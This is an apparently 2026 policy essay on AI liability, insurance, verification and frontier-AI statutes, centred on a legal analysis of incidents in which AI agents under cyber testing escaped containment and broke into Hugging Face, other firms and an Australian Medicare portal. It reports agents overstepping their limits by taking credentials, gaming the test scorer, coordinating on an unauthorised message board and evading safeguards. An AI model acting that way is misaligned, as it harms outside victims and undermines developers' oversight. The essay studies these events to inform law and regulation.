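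A hypothetical AI product injures 1,000 customers a year. Each has $100,000 in medical bills, which health insurers pay because nobody can prove negligence. Strict liability would make the developer more careful and prevent 100 of the injuries, saving $10 million. But the developer would have to insure against the other 900, which cost $90 million. Even if health insurers recovered all $90 million and cut their premiums to match, lawyers and claims handling might add 30 per cent, or $27 million. After the $10 million saving, customers would be $17 million worse off.

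Geistfeld's argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to people with good health insurance. Health insurance does not replace lost wages or compensate for pain, and some people have none. Logue adds, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, that health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so customers have little financial reason to avoid them. Strict liability would put the cost of injuries into the product's price, where customers would notice it.

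Logue limits this part of his proposal to physical injuries that are separate enough to insure, so his dispute with Geistfeld is not mainly about catastrophes. For catastrophes, the savings from prevention could far exceed the cost of duplicate insurance, but private insurers may not sell enough cover.

### A federal backstop in stages

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large and too closely correlated for private insurers. The government would first set up a database of AI incidents, so that officials and insurers could learn which losses are common and which are uninsurable. Developers or their insurers would pay the first layer of a large loss, perhaps $500 million, an industry fund in the low tens of billions would pay the next, and the government would pay only what remained. These amounts are close to those in the nuclear liability scheme, but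 CSIS considers the exact figures less important than having the industry pay before taxpayers do.

The statute would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. This would avoid a dispute like Merck's after a disaster, when victims need money quickly. But these terms would be hard to write because nobody has yet seen the kind of failure the fund is meant to cover.

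Developers who expect the government to bear the largest losses have less reason to prevent them, even in years without an accident. Critics make the same objection to the Price-Anderson cap. CSIS says that the government backstop would cost nothing if private insurance proved sufficient, because it would never be used, but this leaves out the effect on developers' incentives. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could require security measures and charge premiums in return for its guarantee. Premiums based on each developer's risk would restore some of the incentive.

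To give insurers better information, CSIS also wants governments to license independent verification organisations. These would test AI systems against measurable standards, and passing would bring some legal benefit. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and paid for the CSIS paper.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the state schemes bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a strict verifier could still lose customers to a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers.

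CSIS also expects insurers to keep verifiers honest, because an insurer that relies on a bad report loses its own money. A bill proposed in Ohio would weaken this safeguard by presuming that a verified developer is not liable for harms within the verified category. Victims would find it harder to win, so the insurer would pay fewer claims and have less reason to question the report.

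## Do these laws reach harm done before a model is released?

A court or an insurer usually looks at an AI model after customers have started using it. But in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for their own research broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a long task without step-by-step instructions. The damage was modest, but the break-ins are a hard case for laws that are normally triggered by a sale or a shipment.

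### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. It had left off some safeguards because they would have hidden the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the tests isolated from the internet. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to the agents' search for answers to the test. The agents took a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services, according to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026).

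A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had opened to a small group of partners in June, played a smaller part.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. These agents spent much of their effort trying to trick the test's scorer. OpenAI says that this did not raise their scores, because its own scorer did not check what they were trying to fake.

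Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that it made the connection the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

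Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published software that ran on 15 outside systems, and the model took credentials from a security company. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

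The instructions had told all three models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the cases on 24 July and contacted the victims three days later. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

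The third example comes from Australia, where in June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got round blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

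The government was angrier about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

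### No shipment and no customer

The break-ins probably did not involve exporting a model. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the company's systems, and OpenAI has not described any such transfer. The weights stayed on the companies' servers while the agents sent commands over the internet. The software that Mythos 5 published may have reached computers abroad, but the American control on hacking tools does not cover intrusion software itself.

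A licensing system would not have prevented the tests, because a company that tests its own model in its own country has no foreign recipient to declare. If an agent copied its own weights to a server in another country, BIS would have to decide whether to treat this as an export by the company or as a loss similar to theft.

Product liability has a similar gap because strict liability generally applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. If a carmaker's prototype breaks through the fence of a test track and hits a cyclist, she can sue in negligence, but the carmaker has not sold or distributed the prototype. Hugging Face is in the cyclist's position. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which would help a product claim, but OpenAI's account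 contradicts this. A claim based on GPT-5.6 Sol would be somewhat stronger because OpenAI supplied that model to partners, although not in the form it was testing, which had reduced safeguards.

The EU's new product liability directive would not help Hugging Face either. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. The directive also gives only natural persons a right to compensation, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

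### Carelessness is easier to prove than loss

Negligence law does not require a sale. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused a loss that the law compensates. Causation would be unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI's logs recorded much of what the agents did and the company has published a technical report about it. Victims of a released model rarely get that much evidence before suing. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached would have had no case if it had kept quiet.

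There is also good evidence of a breach of duty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were leaving their test environments. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May finding was, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs. OpenAI can reply that the agents used an unknown flaw in another company's software. This is a reasonable defence for the first escape but a weaker one for July, when OpenAI already had evidence that its isolation could fail.

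The precaution missing in Anthropic's case would have taken less effort. The company concedes that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before testing and watched the logs in real time. Under the Hand formula, a check that takes an engineer a few hours is worth making even if the expected harm is small.

Loss is the harder element to establish, because courts readily compensate injuries and damaged property but often refuse claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas storage site could not sue in negligence for lost income, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face mostly had to pay for investigation and repairs. It could argue that the agents damaged its servers by altering the data on them, but courts might not accept that as property damage.

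California's computer crime statute fits this kind of loss better because it lets the owner of a hacked computer recover the cost of checking what an intruder changed. But the intruder must have acted "knowingly", so carelessness is not enough. The developer's conduct and the victim's costs may therefore fall under different laws.

A suit filed on 29 September may test whether the computer crime statute applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, accuses OpenAI of violating the statute through its agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which relays the complaint and reporting by WIRED, says that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST does not own any of the hacked computers, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction over a company's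 illegal conduct if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the attack. Its argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case brought by a medical association.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section, like the Future of Life Institute's model bills, bars a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove every element of the hacking claim, including knowledge. OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face and apparently did not know about the attack while it was happening.

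LASST could answer that the agents' own reasoning supplies the knowledge. Its complaint cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If employees had written those words while breaking into a company for their employer, a court might well attribute their knowledge to the employer. But courts have no established rule for doing the same with text that a model generates.

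### Reservoirs, tigers and employees

Long before software, courts had rules for dangerous things that escape and for living beings that act by themselves. The best-known escape case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (House of Lords, 1868). Contractors building a reservoir for Rylands, a mill owner, found disused mine shafts beneath it and did not seal them properly, and the water burst through into Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Under the resulting rule, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land for an unusual use is liable if it escapes and causes damage.

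Applied to AI, this rule would make a developer pay whenever a dangerous test escaped containment. The developer also could not blame its contractor, which would matter for the failure Anthropic shared with Irregular, though the two are not in dispute. But the rule is a poor fit for these incidents. English courts treat it as protection for neighbouring land, and it requires an escape. In 1947 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector injured in an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. The weights of the agents in the Hugging Face incident likewise never left OpenAI's servers. The Australian government could not rely on it for the Medicare breach, because Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

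Most American courts would instead ask whether testing such agents is abnormally dangerous. OpenAI's best defence in negligence is that no reasonable precaution would have revealed the unknown flaw. That defence would hurt it on this question, because it implies that care cannot make the tests safe. Anthropic's incidents suggest that care can, because an ordinary check would have prevented them.

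The law classifies animals by how dangerous their kind is. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm that tigers typically do, however carefully the keeper confines it. The keeper of a dog is traditionally liable without fault only if the keeper knew, or had reason to know, that this dog was unusually dangerous. Statutes in many American states, including California, have removed that requirement for dog bites. Under an older rule, the owner of straying livestock is often liable for the damage the animals do on a neighbour's land, even if they have never strayed before.

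Under the traditional dog rule, OpenAI would probably have been liable by July, because a team had seen an agent misbehave in May and the agents in a test can all be copies of one model. After the disclosures of July and August, any developer testing a model with strong hacking skills would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk. But the rule discourages developers from examining their logs, because a developer that never does so can say it knew nothing. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs would have increased its exposure to liability. The tiger rule avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which models it covers. Unlike a zoologist's description of a species, that decision may need revising, because a few weeks of further training can change a model's behaviour.

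Developers also have more influence over their models than most keepers have over animals, so a developer is more like someone who trains a dog to open gates than someone who only owns the dog. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded attempts to probe the test system, which may have made the research model more likely to do the same in July.

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. In 1834 an English judge said that an employer is liable when an employee makes a detour on the employer's business, but not when he is on "a frolic of his own". Forbidding the act doesn't necessarily protect the employer. A salesman who steals a competitor's customer list to meet his target may well still be acting within the scope of his job.

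Most of the agents' conduct would pass this test, because they were trying to complete work that OpenAI or Anthropic had assigned. But OpenAI also describes agents that dropped their own tasks to collect credentials and other resources for the group, which looks more like a frolic and might fail the test. Even then, a court might reason, as California's courts often do with human employees, that the employer should bear risks typical of its business.

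Of the three rules, the employer rule most naturally fits an agent that follows instructions, but it has a technical flaw. The employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and an AI system cannot commit one in law because it has no legal duties. Weil's Rhode Island bill deals with this by treating the system's conduct as wrong if it would have been wrong for a person. Even then, the Anthropic cases would be hard. An employee who broke into an office after being told it was a film set, and who believed this, would lack the knowledge that hacking laws require. The fault would lie mainly with whoever gave the false instruction, so the claim would again be one of ordinary negligence.

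### What a laboratory would have to do

Biological research oversight fits these incidents better than any of the liability rules, because it governs the work itself, whether or not anything is sold or anyone is harmed. Laboratories match their precautions to the organism using four biosafety levels. American laboratories that hold listed pathogens must tell the government immediately when they discover a release and file a written report within seven days.

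An AI version would classify tests by what the model could do with its safeguards off if the isolation failed. A test of a leading model's hacking skills would need the strictest level, with no route to the internet, an independent check of the isolation, and live monitoring by staff who could stop the test. Reviewers outside the test team would ask whether the team could learn the same thing from a less capable model or an easier target. Anthropic now accepts that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

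The May warning at OpenAI shows why authority to stop the work matters as much as the physical barrier. Someone saw the problem, but the people deciding whether to continue did not understand its importance. A laboratory usually has a biosafety officer to receive such reports. An AI company would need someone similar who is not responsible for finishing the test on schedule.

Containment is also harder in AI than in biology. A virus may leak through a torn glove, but it cannot search its containment for weak points, as AI agents did with OpenAI's isolation. A laboratory can also test an air filter against particles of known size, whereas an AI developer has to build an enclosure before it knows how capable the model is of escaping. Containment would therefore need to be checked again for each new model.

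Regulators would have to choose a trigger and a deadline for reporting. A duty that applied only after death or physical injury would not have covered any of the 2026 incidents. Unauthorised access to an outside system is a better trigger because it is easy to recognise and does not depend on how much harm followed. If developers had to notify the victim within 72 hours of confirming a breach, Anthropic would roughly have met the deadline, while OpenAI would have missed it by almost four weeks in the Australian case. The deadline should run from discovery, but this works only if developers also have a duty to look for breaches, since OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach.

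Somebody also has to establish the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Its own six-day investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, which a statutory investigator would not need. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions they identify.

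### Investigations and state lawsuits

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI when LASST filed its case. LASST's founder told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this but did not name them. OpenAI had by then given Hugging Face access to its restricted security tools, and the two companies were working together on repairs. A victim in that position may gain more from the developer's help than from damages, so private lawsuits put little pressure on the developer.

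In August a coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* describes this as a new suit, but WIRED reports it as part of the case Florida brought in June. On 12 November nonprofits went further and asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

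California's own suit, filed on 16 November after a subpoena in October, is the most important of these. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for telling the public that its tests were under strict control, and of creating a public nuisance (harm to a whole community). Neither claim requires the state to show a product, a customer or a loss of its own. In the complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pointing to a problem shared across the industry is a weak answer to a charge of carelessness, as the 1932 tugboat case shows.

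The nuisance claim is less certain than the deception claim. A nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and so far the agents have harmed a limited number of organisations. California relies on the danger of future attacks, which it says outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can argue that the tests exist to find dangerous abilities before release, so a court that made them too legally risky could leave the public less safe. The state has a good reply, because it objects only to how OpenAI ran the tests. California courts have also read nuisance law broadly, notably in a 2017 ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes.

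The fines would be small. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost it far more. None of these suits had produced a reported ruling on the merits or a settlement by early December.

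The count of 80 came from OpenAI itself, which shows a difficulty in combining lawsuits with incident reporting. A company that expects its reports to be cited in lawsuits has a reason to look less carefully and write less down. Lawmakers could bar the state from basing a fine on a report that was filed promptly, while still letting victims prove the same facts from other evidence.

In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned of "legal consequences", according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Prosecutors would face much the same obstacle as LASST, because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised.

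## Should advanced AI have its own statute?

In 2026 American officials used export law to take a chatbot offline and unfair-competition law to challenge how a company tested its models. No federal statute dealt directly with either problem. Officials, scholars and companies disagree about whether Congress should write one, and especially about whether it should let the government stop a release.

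### Three positions

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, prefers to use the government's existing powers. At the House hearing in July, a Texas Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. He expects further rules on model releases, but he treats the president's executive order of 2 June as the current framework.

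Regulators can use existing powers now, while a new statute can take years to enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. However, export law does not cover an American who misuses a model within the United States, or a test that goes wrong before a model's release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies.

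Alan Rozenshtein argues that if the US government means to treat frontier models as national-security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress should pass a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei had asked for something similar two days before the June export order. He wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

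Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, but the company's proposal would exempt most start-ups. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

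The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the government should not be able to switch off a laboratory's products whenever someone reports a vulnerability, because every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching. It expects foreign customers to respond to such shutdowns by looking for alternatives to American models.

R Street and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, since R Street also wants rules that are "durable and predictable". R Street's comparison with software is weakest for grave flaws, which are rare. A company can patch a model on its own servers, but it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. A statute would have to distinguish grave flaws from ordinary ones in terms a court could check, which Commerce did not do in June.

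### What governments have adopted so far

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on cooperation. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, but R Street reports that the president dropped it after industry leaders complained of delay.

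The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's approach to the Wassenaar controls on sensors and lasers, because both treat a commercial technology as something governments should examine early. Unlike those controls, the order requires no licence. The research service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly or if 30 days is too short. The order also applies only to cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

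Section 3 of the order gives officials no authority to create mandatory licensing for AI models, but section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. R Street reads section 3 as a bar on such licensing and accuses the administration of imposing it anyway through the export order ten days later. R Street has found a contradiction in policy, but probably not a breach of the earlier order.

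Several states have made some duties compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, publish test results with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because each company writes its own framework, a company can weaken the duty to follow it by promising little.

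The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual outside audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups all three as transparency bills, and Amodei now considers transparency insufficient.

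| Measure | What it asks of the largest developers | Can officials stop a release? | Closest older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; they may offer early access | No | Dual-use controls, without the licence |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | No | Company disclosure rules |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties; report incidents within 72 hours | No | Company disclosure rules |
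| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual outside audits | No | Financial audits |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes | Product safety law |

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which might include some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic would probably not have had to report its own three break-ins. Anthropic's proposed federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), has the same limit.

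Two other California laws concern the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. Both borrow from professions such as accounting, where the public relies on private examiners whom the state can discipline.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and test the model, if necessary with access to its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, compared with a maximum of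 $3 million per violation in Illinois.

A recall would achieve little once a provider had published the weights. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would probably not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Could a regulator approve models before sale?

All of these measures let a developer release a model without first getting permission. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers need permission, and each must produce a particular kind of evidence to get it.

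A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States asks the FDA to approve it for a stated use. The company normally has to run controlled trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits for that use against its side effects. It aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application.

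A general-purpose model has no single use to test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, still contains a similar comparison, weighing a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risks and taking account of the probability and size of each (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Suppose a model might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million, which the value of the model's help to programmers could easily exceed. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion. A regulator cannot determine from a trial which of these probabilities is right.

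Aircraft regulators routinely deal with the risk of rare disasters. The manufacturer of a large passenger aircraft has to show that any failure that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers show this by measuring how often each part fails and combining the results, rather than by flying a prototype for billions of hours. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems that each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

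AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they know much less about whether the layers fail independently. Suppose one harmful request in 1,000 gets past a model's training to refuse, and one in 1,000 gets past a separate classifier. If the failures are independent, one request in a million gets past both, but if the same disguised wording works against both layers, the rate could be close to one in 1,000.

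Testing the whole system may avoid this problem, but only if the testers' attempts resemble those that real attackers will make. Under that assumption, if a tester makes *n* attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Three million failed attempts, which a computer can make, would therefore support a claim of less than one in a million. But real attackers search for whatever the testers missed, and one who finds a method that works can repeat it and publish it.

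Fable 5 had undergone thousands of hours of testing before Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards, so a regulator with the power to refuse approval might well have approved it. The reasoning of some models also includes statements that they are probably being tested, which makes it harder to assume that they will behave the same way in use.

Evaluations can support more modest decisions. They can show that a model has a dangerous skill, and sometimes that it clearly lacks one, for instance if it fails the easy parts of a task even with expert help. Inspectors can also check whether a developer secures its weights and ran the tests it promised. A regulator could use this evidence to clear weaker models quickly and require strong safeguards for any model whose danger it could not rule out. The evidence would not justify certifying a leading model as safe to the standard of an airliner.

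A regulator that approves advanced AI would also need the power to withdraw approval. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the work, then grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. Delay is also a problem, because a ten-month review would outlast the four-month lead over open models that Epoch AI measured.

### Designing a power to stop a release

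OpenAI and Anthropic published rival proposals for a federal law within eight days of each other in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. The paper adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

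Anthropic offers options for a law that would let an agency act if a developer had not completed its reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To keep the agency from abusing these powers, the law could require it to ask a court for these remedies, with temporary measures for imminent dangers, and to treat equally capable models alike.

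Under these rules, Commerce could not have relied on Amazon's findings alone in June, because Amazon invests in Anthropic and so would not count as an independent evaluator. The rules would protect a company against biased findings from a competitor or investor, but they could also slow the response to a true warning.

One of Anthropic's optional safeguards goes too far by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If a developer and a lenient evaluator both judged a model safe, government scientists who disagreed could act only if they found fault with the evaluator's qualifications or access. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, which is a reason to let the agency rely on the government's own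 testers.

The FRONTIER Act gives the government more discretion. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could seek a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

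The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would supply much of the process missing in June. But Lutnick's letter also cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might argue that an export order on that ground falls outside the limit. Congress could close this gap by stating in the bill how it affects BIS's powers.

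### When a statute meets a lawsuit

In most American states, a developer can use its compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care in court, but compliance does not settle the matter. A jury may decide that the statute set only a minimum and that a careful company would have done more.

Legislatures can give companies legal protection for approved or certified products. For almost three decades Michigan shielded the makers of FDA-approved drugs from most product liability suits, until lawmakers repealed the shield in 2023. The first version of California's SB 813 would have helped developers of certified models defend suits over injuries and property damage. Without an express provision like these, a certificate is only evidence that the developer took care. Anthropic's framework would give compliant developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in their favour, unlike the Illinois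 shield that OpenAI once supported.

A defendant's breach of a statute can help the victim prove negligence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats the breach as negligence if the legislature passed the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. In some states, including California, the breach instead creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

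The doctrine works best for rules that require a specific precaution, such as lights on a vehicle at night, and would help less with laws that mainly require documents. In 1926 New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not by itself prove that he had treated a patient carelessly. A developer that failed to publish a report could make the same argument. The victim would have a better case if the developer had skipped a test that its own framework required, but would still have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to prevent the injury.

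Federal law can also remove a state claim altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption. Two Supreme Court cases show how much this depends on a statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart operation. The FDA had approved the device before sale, and the Court held that federal law blocked his main claims. Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the Court read that word to include tort duties. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm after an injection to sue over the drug's warnings, although the FDA had approved the label. Congress had passed no similar clause for drugs.

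People who want an "FDA for AI" should therefore look closely at any pre-emption clause. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the Act preserves generally applicable law, which should protect ordinary negligence and product liability suits. A developer might still cite *Riegel* if a jury found it negligent for not hiring an auditor, because the verdict would in effect require auditing. An explicit clause preserving tort claims, which Anthropic recommends, would remove the doubt.

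The bill may restrict lawsuits against licensed verifiers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, describes broad immunity for them, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If the summary is accurate, victims would have little legal recourse against a careless verifier, so the regulator would have to supervise verifiers more closely.

### Washington and the states

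As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted the states' frontier AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

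Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws by executive order. He is right about the order itself, because only a valid federal law or regulation, or a court applying the Constitution, can override a state statute. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, but Butler's group also disputes the commission's authority.

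Federal pressure may still have affected state decisions. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

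Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry trade group, points to state online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can use to do so. His group claims pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on his assumptions. Conflicting rules burden small companies, but the state frontier laws apply to developers that can easily afford to file a second report.

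The first draft of the federal bill, in June, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. It would also have required audits every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The version that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July has the narrower clause on developers' obligations.

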